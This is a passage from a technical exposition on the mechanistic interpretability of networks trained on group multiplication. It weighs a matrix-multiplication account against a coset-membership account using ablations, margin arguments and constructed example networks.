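the rotation by 120 degrees that represents $(123)$. Step 3 undoes each candidate in turn and takes the trace of whatever is left. The candidate $(123)$ leaves the identity matrix, with trace 2. The candidates $e$ and $(132)$ leave rotations by 120 and 240 degrees, and a rotation by $\theta$ has trace $2\cos\theta$, so both score $-1$. A swap leaves a reflection, whose eigenvalues 1 and $-1$ cancel.

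The same reasoning works for any irrep. Since $R(g)^{|G|}$ is the identity, the eigenvalues of $R(g)$ are roots of unity. Their sum can equal $d_R$ only if all of them are 1, and then $R(g)$ is the identity matrix.

With an unfaithful irrep such as the sign, the algorithm cannot distinguish $ab$ from other elements with the same matrix. Such irreps can still be useful in combination, because a sum of characters reaches its maximum only where each character reaches its own.

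For a cyclic group, $R(a)$ is a rotation by an angle proportional to $a$, and the logits are cosines of $a+b-c$. The trigonometric algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found earlier in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113 is therefore a special case of the algorithm Chughtai and colleagues describe.

### Multiplication in a hidden layer

Only step 2 needs a nonlinearity. For step 1, the embeddings can store the entries of $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ as a lookup table. For step 3, the unembedding can compute the trace because it is linear in the entries of $R(ab)$.

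A quadratic network can do step 2 exactly, because a pair of its neurons can compute a product. The network in the proof of the margin theorem carries out the algorithm, and its unembedding sums the products $R(a)_{ij}R(b)_{jk}$ over $j$.

With ReLUs the sign irrep is the easy case. Write $s$ and $t$ for the signs of $a$ and $b$. Four neurons suffice:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(s-t)-\mathrm{ReLU}(t-s)=|s+t|-|s-t|=2st.$$

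Chughtai and colleagues found neurons of all four kinds in their main network. (Their printed formula adds all four terms, which would give the constant 2, but the output weights they report have opposite signs for the two pairs, as the calculation requires.)

They did not work out the corresponding circuit for larger matrices. They give a ReLU formula for multiplying numbers that are all $-1$, 0 or 1, but the formula needs biases, which their hidden layer lacks. They expect the network to use something similar and suspect it multiplies only approximately.

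### Evidence from a network trained on $S_5$

Chughtai and colleagues studied one ReLU network for $S_5$ in detail. They trained it for 250,000 full-batch steps using the AdamW optimizer with a weight decay of 1.

If the algorithm is right, the logits should be sums of characters. The cosine similarity between the logits and the characters was 0.767 for the standard irrep, 0.509 for the sign irrep and zero for the others. Different characters are orthogonal, so the squares of these similarities can be added, and the standard and sign characters together account for about 85% of the variance of the logits.

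The weights contained the same two irreps. The standard irrep accounted for 93% of each input embedding and the sign irrep for 7%, whereas random weights would give about 13% and 1%. The two irreps accounted for 84.5% and 9.6% of the unembedding, leaving 6% unexplained. Of the 128 hidden neurons, 119 belonged to the standard irrep and seven to the sign irrep; the other two never fired.

Chughtai and colleagues then looked for $R(ab)$ in the hidden activations by measuring how much of each neuron's variance comes from the entries of $R(a)$, $R(b)$ and $R(ab)$. For sign neurons, each of the three matrices accounted for a third. A single ReLU must produce this split, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+t)=\frac12(1+s+t+st)$ when $s$ and $t$ are $\pm1$. For standard neurons, the entries of $R(ab)$ accounted for only 11.3%. From this component of the activations, they recovered the $4\times4$ matrices $R(ab)$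 with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$.

The most direct evidence comes from ablations, in which the researchers removed or replaced parts of the network and measured the loss again. A network that gave all 120 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.79.

| Change to the $S_5$ network | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.0000024 |
| replace the neurons with the entries of $R(ab)$ | 0.0000007 |
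| remove $R(ab)$ for the sign irrep from the activations | 0.0009 |
| remove $R(ab)$ for the standard irrep from the activations | 7.55 |
| keep only the unexplained 6% of the unembedding | 4.80 |
| remove both characters from the logits | 7.60 |

Removing the components in $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ made no difference, although they account for more than three quarters of the variance of the standard neurons. The network therefore depends on the small component in $R(ab)$.

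The way the irreps emerged during training also fits the margin account, at least in outline. The network first memorized its training data, in about 2,000 steps, and the sum of its squared weights peaked at the end of that phase. Over the next 85,000 steps the weights shrank and the irrep-based solution took over, but the test loss stayed high until the network shed what remained of the memorized solution. Chughtai and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, since the irrep-based solution achieves the same performance with smaller weights.

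### The same algorithm with different irreps

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four random seeds for each, to check whether the first network was a special case. The groups were the cyclic groups $C_{113}$ and $C_{118}$, the symmetry groups $D_{59}$ and $D_{61}$ of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and $S_5$, $S_6$ and $A_5$. They trained both the ReLU network and a one-layer transformer. The table gives averages for the ReLU networks. The last column is the loss after removing all hidden activity except the component in $R(ab)$ for the irreps that the network uses.

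| Group | Left embedding in these irreps | Unembedding | Hidden activations | Part in $R(ab)$ | Test loss | Loss with $R(ab)$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $C_{113}$ | 99.5% | 98.1% | 90.3% | 12.0% | 0.000016 | 0.0069 |
| $C_{118}$ | 99.8% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 13.3% | 0.0000054 | 0.0036 |
| $D_{59}$ | 99.7% | 98.5% | 87.7% | 12.4% | 0.0000063 | 0.0000016 |
| $D_{61}$ | 99.3% | 98.3% | 87.6% | 12.5% | 0.000018 | 0.0000017 |
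| $S_5$ | 100.0% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 12.1% | 0.000010 | 0.0000002 |
| $S_6$ | 99.7% | 93.7% | 86.4% | 9.0% | 0.000050 | 0.0000027 |
| $A_5$ | 99.0% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 10.3% | 0.000019 | 0.0000005 |

The embeddings consist almost entirely of a few irreps in every case. The evidence that only $R(ab)$ matters is less consistent. Restricting the activations to $R(ab)$ lowered the loss for all the non-commutative groups but raised it in six of the eight networks trained on cyclic groups, to between 0.003 and 0.01. In one transformer trained on $C_{118}$, the loss rose from almost zero to 1.01.

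These experiments tested *universality*, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions. Weak universality means that all the networks follow the same principles, in this case by implementing the algorithm with some set of irreps. Strong universality means that they also learn the same irreps. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that only the weak version holds.

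The irreps that trained networks use are clear evidence against the strong version. Of the four ReLU networks for $S_5$, two used only the sign and standard irreps, one also used a five-dimensional irrep, and one used four irreps. A maximum-margin network would use all six non-trivial irreps. For $S_6$, a ReLU network used five irreps and a transformer used one. Transformers generally used fewer irreps than ReLU networks, although they have more parameters.

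Chughtai and colleagues also trained 50 ReLU networks on $S_5$, changing only the random seed. The networks learned the sign and standard irreps most often, and none learned the six-dimensional irrep. They consistently learned the sign irrep first, but did not learn the others in order of dimension.

The standard irrep was more common than its product with the sign irrep, which surprised Chughtai and colleagues because both have dimension 4 and the product performs better for the same weight norm. The right answer scores 4 under either irrep, but the best wrong answer scores 2 under the standard irrep and only 1 under the product. Networks learn the sign irrep early, which removes most of this advantage, because adding half the sign character raises the gap between the right answer and the best wrong one from 2 to 3 for the standard irrep and leaves it at 3 for the product.

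*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* explains the preference by the number of neurons required. In the circuits it describes, an irrep needs a set of vectors that its matrices permute, and one neuron for each ordered pair of those vectors. The smallest such set has 5 vectors for the standard irrep and 10 for its product with the sign, so the circuits need 25 and 100 neurons. The six-dimensional irrep needs 20 vectors and therefore 400 neurons, but the networks had 128. On this explanation, the width of the network limits the choice of irreps, whereas width plays no part in the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues.

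### A network that passes the same tests without multiplying matrices

The measurements show $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ at the input of the hidden layer and a component in $R(ab)$ at its output. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* objects that Chughtai and colleagues treat the step in between as a black box. The objection matters because a very different calculation can produce the same measurements.

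Here is a network for $S_5$ that does so, a simple case of the circuits described in that paper. Give the numbers 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and write $q(i)$ for the value of $i$. The network has one ReLU neuron for each of the 25 pairs $(k,l)$, with input weights

$$u(a)=q\big(a^{-1}(k)\big),\qquad v(b)=-q\big(b(l)\big).$$

Its output weight $w(c)$ is $-1$ if $c$ sends $l$ to $k$, and 0 otherwise. The logits are then

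$$f(a,b)_c=-\sum_{l=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(q\big(a^{-1}c(l)\big)-q\big(b(l)\big)\Big).$$

If $c=ab$, then $a^{-1}c=b$, so every difference is zero and the logit is zero. For any other $c$, the five differences add up to zero but are not all zero, so at least one is positive and the logit is negative. The network therefore gets every product right by comparing values, without multiplying $R(a)$ by $R(b)$.

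Yet all its weights lie in the standard irrep, once we add $\frac15$ to every output weight, which shifts all the logits for a given input equally. The variance of its neurons also divides up almost exactly as in the trained network:

| Component | Standard neurons in the trained network | Neurons in the constructed network |
|---|---|---|
| $R(a)$ | 39.6% | 38.8% |
| $R(b)$ | 37.1% | 38.8% |
| $R(ab)$ | 11.3% | 11.8% |
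| remainder | 12.1% | 10.6% |

The ablations also give the same results. The contributions of the $R(a)$ and $R(b)$ components do not depend on $c$ after summing over the neurons, so removing them changes nothing. Keeping only the $R(ab)$ component makes the logits a multiple of the standard character plus a constant, and doubles the margin from 2 to 4. Removing that component gives wrong answers the highest logits.

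Even the matrices can be recovered from these 25 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues recover them by projecting the activations onto the 16 entries of $R(ab)$ and then changing basis. This method yields the matrices exactly for any network whose neurons cover all 16 directions, as these 25 do.

Saying that such a network computes $R(ab)$ describes its output fairly, since the $R(ab)$ component is the only part of its activations that matters, but it leaves out how the neurons produce that component. The algorithm also requires embeddings that store the matrix $R(a)$, whereas the constructed network stores only the product of $R(a)$ with one fixed vector, so its embeddings have rank 4. Chughtai and colleagues report embeddings of rank 17, with 16 dimensions for the standard irrep and 1 for the sign. Their network therefore cannot consist of a single set of such neurons plus a sign circuit, but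 four sets with different values of $q$ could supply the 16 dimensions, and the 119 standard neurons are enough for four sets.

Across the four $S_5$ networks, characters accounted for between 39% and 85% of the variance of the logits. Chughtai and colleagues attributed the unexplained variance to the limited ability of ReLUs to multiply. But the character accounts for only 53% in the constructed network, where every neuron works exactly as intended. A low figure may instead mean that the network computes another function that also peaks at $c=ab$. Stander and colleagues repeated the experiment and found evidence of matrix multiplication only for the sign irrep.

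## The view that networks track membership in cosets

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, with the same architecture, weight decay and fraction of the multiplication table (40%) as Chughtai and colleagues. They concluded that the networks find a product by elimination. Each hidden neuron corresponds to one coset and fires only if the product lies outside it. The output weights then lower the logits of the elements in that coset, and the correct product is the only element whose logit no neuron lowers.

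### The sign neuron

The simplest neurons test whether the product is even. The even permutations form a normal subgroup with two cosets, the even and the odd permutations. In the example that Stander and colleagues describe, the neuron's input from $a$ is $-x$ if $a$ is even and $x$ if it is odd, and the input from $b$ has the opposite signs. There are four cases:

| $a$ | $b$ | Product | Sum before the ReLU | Activation |
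|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | even | 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | odd | $2x$ | $2x$ |
| even | odd | odd | $-2x$ | 0 |

The sum before the ReLU separates even products from odd ones, but the ReLU outputs zero for one of the two odd cases, just as it does for even products. A positive activation therefore means the product is odd, but when the activation is zero, the product is even only two times out of three. A second neuron with both input signs reversed fires only in the odd case that the first one misses.

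The two accounts coincide for this neuron, because the sign irrep is constant on each of the two cosets and multiplying two signs is the same as computing the parity of the product.

### Neurons for pairs of conjugate subgroups

The only normal subgroups of $S_5$ are the trivial subgroup, $A_5$, and $S_5$ itself. The product of two cosets of a non-normal subgroup is usually not a coset, but the networks rely on particular pairs of cosets whose product is a coset.

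Let $H_i$ be the subgroup of permutations that leave $i$ in place. The right cosets of $H_1$ sort permutations by which number they send to 1, and the left cosets of $H_5$ sort them by where they send 5. Suppose $a$ sends $j$ to 1 and $b$ sends 5 to $k$. Then $ab$ sends 5 to $a(k)$, which is 1 exactly when $j=k$. So each right coset of $H_1$ has one partner among the left cosets of $H_5$. Multiplying an element of the first by an element of the second always gives a permutation that sends 5 to 1. The 24 permutations that do this form both a right coset of $H_1$ and a left coset of $H_5$. Multiplying two cosets that are not partners gives all 96 permutations that do not send 5 to 1.

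Stander and colleagues found a neuron that exploits this. Its input from $a$ is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the right coset of $H_1$, and its input from $b$ runs from −4 to 4 over the partner cosets of $H_5$. With the cosets in numerical order, the sums before the ReLU are:

| | $b$ sends 5 to 1 | 5 to 2 | 5 to 3 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ sends 1 to 1 | **0** | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
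| $a$ sends 2 to 1 | −2 | **0** | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| $a$ sends 3 to 1 | −4 | −2 | **0** | 2 | 4 |
| $a$ sends 4 to 1 | −6 | −4 | −2 | **0** | 2 |
| $a$ sends 5 to 1 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | **0** |

Each cell represents 576 of the 14,400 input pairs. The inputs cancel only on the diagonal, where the product lies in the shared coset. The ReLU also sets the ten negative cells to zero, so the neuron fires for 40% of the pairs. The product is always outside the coset when the neuron fires, and it is inside the coset for a third of the pairs on which the neuron does not fire.

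The same pairing of cosets exists for any subgroup and any of its conjugates, including the subgroup itself. A neuron that pairs $H_1$ with itself tests whether the product leaves 1 in place.

### Twenty-five tests identify a permutation

The subgroups $H_1$ to $H_5$ can be paired in 25 ways, and each pair gives a test of whether the product sends $i$ to $j$. The test is inactive when it does and active otherwise. For example, the permutation that reverses the order of the five numbers leaves 3 in place, so of the five tests for where 3 goes, the ones for 1, 2, 4 and 5 are active and the one for 3 is inactive. Across all 25 tests, the five inactive ones identify the permutation.

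If every test were a perfect switch of equal strength, each candidate $c$ would lose one point for every number that $c$ and $ab$ send to different places. The right answer would lose no points, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by a swap, would lose two.

A single neuron misses half of the products outside its coset. The trained networks compensate by using between one and fifteen neurons for the same coset, with a median of about four. Stander and colleagues illustrate this with four neurons that pair $H_1$ with itself. One neuron's effects on the logits of permutations inside and outside $H_1$ overlap, but adding the four neurons together separates the two sets.

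Having several neurons per coset makes the tests more reliable but is not necessary. The 25-neuron network in the previous section gets every product right with exactly one such neuron for each of the 25 cosets.

### Measuring concentration on cosets

To find out how common such neurons are, Stander and colleagues define the *coset concentration* $C_H(f)$, which compares the variance of a function $f$ within the cosets of $H$ with its variance over the whole group. A value near zero means $f$ is nearly constant on each coset. A value of 1 or more means grouping elements by coset does not reduce the variance. $S_5$ has 156 subgroups and $S_6$ has 1,455, few enough to compute the measure for all of them and assign each neuron to the subgroup with the lowest value.

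More than 99.2% of the neurons had a lowest value below 1. That threshold is lenient when so many subgroups are searched, but most of the values were below $10^{-6}$, which could hardly happen by chance. However, in the median $S_5$ network, 24 of the 128 neurons had lowest values of $10^{-5}$ or above.

The concentration appears during training at about the time the network starts to generalize. One neuron in an $S_5$ network ended up constant on each of the six cosets of a subgroup of order 20. After 100,000 steps the neuron already responded strongly to one of these cosets, but $C_H$ was still 2.96. By step 130,000, $C_H$ had fallen below $10^{-5}$ and the neuron's overall variance had risen from 5.23 to 9.06. In the network whose history Stander and colleagues plot in full, the median $C_H$ dropped from about 1 to almost zero as the loss on unseen pairs fell.

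Every network had a few sign neurons and at least a few neurons for the subgroups that fix one number. Networks that relied mainly on one kind of subgroup usually relied on the kind that fixes one number. Many networks mixed several kinds, including many subgroups that had only one or two neurons each.

Stander and colleagues then removed the less concentrated neurons and measured accuracy again. Removing all neurons with a value of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks and reduced it to 99% and 98% in the other two. With the cutoff at $10^{-5}$, accuracy was still 100% in at least three quarters of the networks. At $10^{-7}$, accuracy collapsed in many networks, but the median network still had perfect accuracy after losing 42 neurons. The most concentrated neurons are therefore usually enough to do the task, although these removals do not show how the neurons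 work together.

### Interventions on the trained networks

The account also makes predictions about what happens when one changes a network in specific ways:

- The left embedding stores right cosets and the right embedding stores left cosets, so exchanging them should ruin the network.
- Reversing the sign of one input should destroy the cancellation. Reversing both should preserve it.
- Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because the neurons would then fire for all products outside their cosets.
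- Noise that pushes the sums upwards should do more harm than noise that pushes them downwards, because it makes silent neurons fire.

All four predictions held for the $S_5$ networks. However, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* reports the same interventions on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are the trivial one and itself, so these networks cannot be using cosets. The table shows both sets of averages.

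| Change to the network | Accuracy, $S_5$ | Loss, $S_5$ | Accuracy, modulo 53 | Loss, modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.99% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| exchange the embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | $2.0\times10^{-6}$ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| reverse the sign of the left input | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| reverse the sign of the right input | 0% | 22.36 | 0% | 17.2 |
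| absolute value instead of ReLU | 100% | $3.7\times10^{-13}$ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| weak noise, mean 0 | 99.99% | $3.0\times10^{-6}$ | 99.51% | 0.075 |
| stronger noise, mean 0 | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| stronger noise, mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| stronger noise, mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The networks for addition started from a higher loss because they had trained for fewer steps, but every intervention changed the results in the same direction.

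The absolute-value result has a simple explanation that does not involve cosets. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\frac12(x+|x|)$, each neuron's output has a linear half and an absolute-value half. If the linear halves cancel across neurons, as they do in the 25-neuron network, switching to the absolute value just doubles the logits. Doubling also explains the size of the improvement. If the original loss on $S_5$ came equally from the ten answers that differ from the right one by a swap, doubled logits would reduce it to about $3.9\times10^{-13}$, close to the observed value. The cancellation also explains why reversing both signs does no harm, since $|x|$ stays the same.

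So these interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their failure to do so is only weak evidence for it. The concentration of individual neurons on cosets is much stronger evidence.

### The case against matrix multiplication

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well, and report that they could not reproduce the rest. The logits correlate with characters, but counting cosets produces the same correlation. In $S_5$, for example, the number of cosets, out of 25, that contain both $ab$ and $c$ equals the standard character of $abc^{-1}$ plus 1. The ablations by Chughtai and colleagues show that certain weights matter, which the coset account also implies.

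They found no sign that the embeddings store representation matrices or that the hidden layer multiplies them, except for the sign irrep. Chughtai and colleagues did report 16-dimensional embeddings for the standard irrep, but the disagreement may be partly about how to describe them, since several sets of coset neurons could also produce such embeddings.

Stander and colleagues also list observations that they think matrix multiplication cannot explain. The first is the concentration on cosets. The matrix algorithm specifies which irrep a neuron's weights should come from, but does not explain why the weights would be constant on cosets. This seems to me their strongest objection, because it concerns a precise property of nearly all the neurons.

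The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, compared with −0.002 for neurons whose subgroups were merely conjugate. The high correlation supports the idea that neurons for one coset act together. The low correlation provides little evidence about irreps, because the output weights for different cosets in the 25-neuron network have an average correlation of only −0.04 even though all the weights lie in the standard irrep.

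Stander and colleagues also note that $S_5$ has far more subgroups than irreps, so the two do not match one to one. Neurons for a subgroup of order 10, the symmetries of a pentagon, were in one of the two five-dimensional irreps in some runs and in the other in different runs. Stander and colleagues regard these as the same circuit, which the matrix account would wrongly split in two. However, the two kinds of neuron differ in how many values they can take. In one of the irreps, any function that is constant on the cosets of this subgroup is also constant on the larger cosets of a subgroup of order 20, so a neuron there can take only six values, while a neuron in the other irrep can take twelve.

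Their last objection is that the matrix account does not predict the improvement from the absolute value. The absolute value also improves the networks for addition modulo 53, which weakens this objection.

Chughtai discussed the project with Stander and colleagues while it was under way, and Nanda told them to "not hold back for fear of offending" him. The detailed reply came from *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, which accepts that neurons concentrate on both cosets and irreps but argues that neither observation explains how the neurons combine. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) still uses the matrix account as the starting point for an extended algorithm.

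### What coset membership leaves undetermined

The fact that a neuron's inputs cancel on one coset does not determine its values elsewhere. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 work well because every product outside the coset gives a sum of at least 2 in absolute value. If two of the five values were almost equal, the inputs would also nearly cancel for many products outside the coset. The coset account does not explain why training finds good values. It specifies little about the output weights except that they are lower inside the coset, and it does not cover the output bias.

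*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* gives extra conditions that guarantee coset neurons achieve perfect accuracy. Each neuron's output weights must be equal for all elements outside its coset and lower for those inside, and the output bias must be zero. For any two different elements, there must also be a coset that contains the second but not the first, and at least one of that coset's neurons must fire whenever the product lies outside the coset. Adding a partner with reversed input signs for each neuron in the 25-neuron network gives a 50-neuron network that meets all these conditions.

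Trained networks do not match the conditions closely. The paper tries to turn the coset account into a proof of accuracy for each of 100 networks trained on $S_5$. The procedure replaces a neuron's input weights with their averages over cosets, computes a lower bound on the margin of the simplified network, and compares it with an upper bound on the error from the simplification. The simplified networks had positive margins, but the error bound was always larger, so the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. Proofs based on a fuller description, which also specifies how neurons relate to one another, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The failure of the coset proofs suggests that coset membership is only part of the explanation, but it is not strong evidence against cosets, because the bounds may be looser than necessary.

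The limited number of neurons is probably one reason networks prefer subgroups that fix one number, and it may also explain why they favour the standard irrep. A subgroup with $k$ conjugates, counting itself, requires $k^2$ tests, so the subgroups that fix one number require 25, those of order 20 require 36, and those that keep a chosen pair of numbers together require 100.

Evidence from $S_6$ supports the idea that the numbers being permuted have no special role. Besides the six subgroups that each fix one number, $S_6$ has six "exceptional" subgroups that are also copies of $S_5$ but fix none. A relabelling of $S_6$ that preserves every product exchanges the two families. The inputs are one-hot and the starting weights are random, so training should favour both families equally on average, and Stander and colleagues found neurons for both.

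Stander and colleagues have no explanation for why coset neurons stay within a single irrep, but suggest that it may result from the margin maximization that Morwani and colleagues describe. For the subgroups that fix one number, a neuron's five values on the cosets only need to add up to zero, which removes the trivial irrep and leaves only the standard one. But up to conjugation, $S_5$ has 17 subgroups other than the trivial one and itself, and for 14 of them the function that marks the subgroup has components in more than one non-trivial irrep. In the trained networks, the values on the cosets still make all irreps but one cancel.

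## Whether coset neurons are also maximum-margin neurons

The margin theorem and the coset account give compatible descriptions of neurons. In the theorem, a neuron's three weight vectors come from one irrep and have the rank-one form built from vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$. In the coset account, its input weights are constant on the cosets of two conjugate subgroups. The main example of a coset neuron for $S_5$ is, up to scale, an optimal neuron for a quadratic network. But many other neurons are also optimal, so the theorem does not explain why training produces coset neurons.

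### Weights are constant on cosets when a subgroup fixes a vector

Take $u(a)=p^{\top}R(a)\,q$ and suppose that every element $h$ of a subgroup $H$ fixes $q$, so that $R(h)q=q$. Then

$$u(ah)=p^{\top}R(a)R(h)\,q=p^{\top}R(a)\,q=u(a),$$

and $u$ is constant on each left coset $aH$. If $H$ fixes $p$ instead, the same argument gives $u(ha)=u(a)$, and $u$ is constant on each right coset $Ha$.

The converse also holds. If $u(ha)=u(a)$ for all $a$, then $R(h^{-1})p-p$ is orthogonal to every vector $R(a)q$. These vectors span the whole space because the irrep has no smaller nonzero invariant subspace, so $h$ fixes $p$. A rank-one neuron is therefore constant on cosets only if some subgroup fixes one of its vectors.

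Now take the $S_5$ neuron with the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The values add up to zero, so they form a vector in the standard irrep, whose matrices permute the coordinates of zero-sum vectors. Let $b_k$ be the vector with $\frac45$ in position $k$ and $-\frac15$ elsewhere. A permutation $g$ sends $b_k$ to $b_{g(k)}$. Choose

$$p=b_1,\qquad q=(4,2,0,-2,-4),\qquad r=-b_5.$$

Then $u(a)$ is the entry of $q$ at the number that $a$ sends to 1, and $v(b)$ is minus the entry of $q$ at the number that $b$ sends 5 to. These are the input weights that Stander and colleagues give. The subgroup $H_1$, which leaves 1 in place, fixes $p$, and $H_5$ fixes $r$. The five values are the entries of the middle vector $q$, which both inputs share.

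The rank-one form also determines the output weights:

$$w(c)=p^{\top}R(c)\,r=-b_1^{\top}b_{c(5)}=\begin{cases}-\tfrac45&\text{if }c\text{ sends 5 to 1,}\\[2pt]\ \ \tfrac15&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They are lower inside the shared coset, as the coset account requires, and equal everywhere outside it. Only the scale of $w$ needs adjusting. An optimal quadratic neuron has $u$, $v$ and $w$ of equal length, but here the squared lengths are 960, 960 and 19.2. Multiplying $w$ by $\sqrt{50}\approx7.07$ makes the lengths equal, and then no neuron of the same norm in the standard irrep has a larger class-weighted margin.

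The output weights are less tidy for other subgroups, such as those of order 12 that map a chosen pair of numbers to itself. One of the five-dimensional irreps has ten vectors that correspond to the ten pairs. If $p$ is the vector for one pair and $-r$ the vector for another, then up to scale $w(c)$ is $-1$ if $c$ sends the second pair onto the first, $\frac13$ if the image shares one number with the first, and $-\frac13$ if it shares none. So the weights outside the coset are not equal, but the version of the coset account that guarantees perfect accuracy requires them to be. Examining a trained neuron of this kind would therefore show which description fits better.

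### The margin does not favour coset neurons

In the proof by Morwani and colleagues, the coefficient matrices affect a neuron's value only through their norms and $\operatorname{tr}(\alpha\beta\gamma^{\top})$. For the rank-one form with $p$, $q$ and $r$ of length 1, the trace is $|p|^2|q|^2|r|^2=1$, so every choice of unit vectors gives the neuron the same value.

Almost none of these choices gives a coset neuron. In the standard irrep of $S_5$, a permutation other than the identity fixes a vector only if two of its coordinates are equal. A random vector almost surely has five different coordinates, so the probability of drawing a coset neuron is zero.

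Whole networks show the same tie, since the optimal construction works with any orthonormal basis. One possible basis for the standard irrep consists of

$$(1,-1,0,0,0),\quad(1,1,-2,0,0),\quad(1,1,1,-3,0),\quad(1,1,1,1,-4),$$

each scaled to length 1. Every one of these vectors has equal coordinates, so all 128 standard neurons are constant on cosets. After a generic rotation of the basis, none of them is, but the logits and the norm are exactly as before.

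We can also build the standard part of an optimal network from neurons of the kind in the example. Fix $q$ and let $p$ and $-r$ each range over the five vectors $b_1,\dots,b_5$. These vectors add up to zero, which removes the squared terms, and $\sum_k b_kb_k^{\top}$ is the identity on zero-sum vectors. The 25 quadratic neurons therefore contribute

$$2\,q^{\top}R(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,q.$$

Summing this over four orthonormal choices of $q$ gives twice the character $\chi(abc^{-1})$, so 100 coset neurons are enough for the standard irrep, compared with 128 in the published construction.

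### How the ReLU changes the comparison

The margin theorem covers only the quadratic activation, while the coset experiments used ReLUs. A ReLU neuron's output grows with the square of its weights, rather than the cube as with the quadratic activation. The matching norm is therefore the ordinary Euclidean norm, and we can ask again which neurons maximize the average class-weighted margin at a fixed norm.

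Start with the middle vector. In a coset neuron like the one above, the activation is zero when the product lies in the coset, and the output weight is the same for all products outside. The average class-weighted margin is then proportional to the average activation. For the square, this is proportional to the sum of $(q_i-q_j)^2$ over all pairs of values. For the ReLU, it is proportional to the sum of $|q_i-q_j|$. Here are three middle vectors, all scaled to a squared length of 40:

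| Middle vector, up to scale | Sum of squared differences | Sum of absolute differences |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) | 200 | 40.0 |
| (3, 3, −2, −2, −2) | 200 | 34.6 |
| (4, −1, −1, −1, −1) | 200 | 28.3 |

The squared differences always add up to the same total, so all choices of values are equally good for a quadratic neuron. The absolute differences add up to $4q_1+2q_2-2q_4-4q_5$ when the values are in descending order. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is largest when $q$ is proportional to $(4,2,0,-2,-4)$. The values in the example are therefore the best ones for a ReLU neuron. Stander and colleagues use them to illustrate the mechanism, so showing that equal spacing is typical would require measurements on many trained neurons.

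The directions of $p$ and $r$ matter too. The relevant quantity is the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(u(a)+v(b))\,w(ab)$ over all inputs, which the class weights only multiply by a constant within one irrep. With $p$, $q$ and $r$ of length 1, it comes to:

| Neuron in the standard irrep | $S_3$ | $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| average over all directions | 0.135 | 0.041 |
| coset neuron, equal spacing, inputs cancel inside the coset | 0.192 | 0.071 |
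| the same neuron with the signs of $v$ and $w$ reversed | 0.096 | 0.035 |

In $S_3$, one can maximize over all rank-one neurons of the standard irrep. Angles in a plane describe the vectors, and the average becomes a sum of products of two factors, each of which has a simple maximum. In the best neurons, $p$ and $-r$ both point at corners of the triangle or both point directly away from corners, and $q$ is perpendicular to one of these directions. The vectors $p$ and $r$ are each fixed by a swap, and the three input values are equally spaced. So in this case the ReLU breaks the tie completely and selects coset neurons.

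Reversing $v$ and $w$ gives a neuron whose inputs reinforce each other inside the coset instead of cancelling. Both versions work equally well in quadratic networks, but for ReLU neurons the reversed version has only half the value.

For $S_5$, the calculation shows that the coset neuron is 72% better than the average rank-one neuron, but not that it is the best. The coset neuron does satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum among all weight vectors, including mixtures of irreps, if we take the slope of the ReLU at zero to be ½ and give $w$ as much squared length as $u$ and $v$ together. To prove a maximum-margin theorem for ReLU networks, we would still have to identify the best neurons for every irrep and combine them into a certificate.

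### The finite sets of vectors in trained networks

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, by Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross, combines cosets and irreps in a single description of trained ReLU networks. Within an irrep, the networks use a finite set $B$ of vectors that the group's matrices permute. The five vectors $b_1,\dots,b_5$ are such a set. Wu et al. found four vectors at the corners of a tetrahedron in networks trained on $S_4$, and twelve at the corners of an icosahedron in networks trained on $A_5$.

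Each set has a circuit with one neuron for every ordered pair of its vectors:

$$f(a,b)_c=-\sum_{p,\,p'\in B}p^{\top}R(c)\,p'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(p^{\top}R(a)\,q-q^{\top}R(b)\,p'\big).$$

These are rank-one neurons with $r=-p'$, and the middle vector $q$ is the same in all of them. The 25-neuron network from the earlier sections is the case where $B$ is the set of five. As $p$ runs through $B$, so does $R(a)p$, and likewise for $p'$ and $R(b^{-1})p'$. Substituting these gives

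$$f(a,b)_c=-\sum_{p,\,p'\in B}p^{\top}R(a^{-1}cb^{-1})\,p'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big(q^{\top}(p-p')\big).$$

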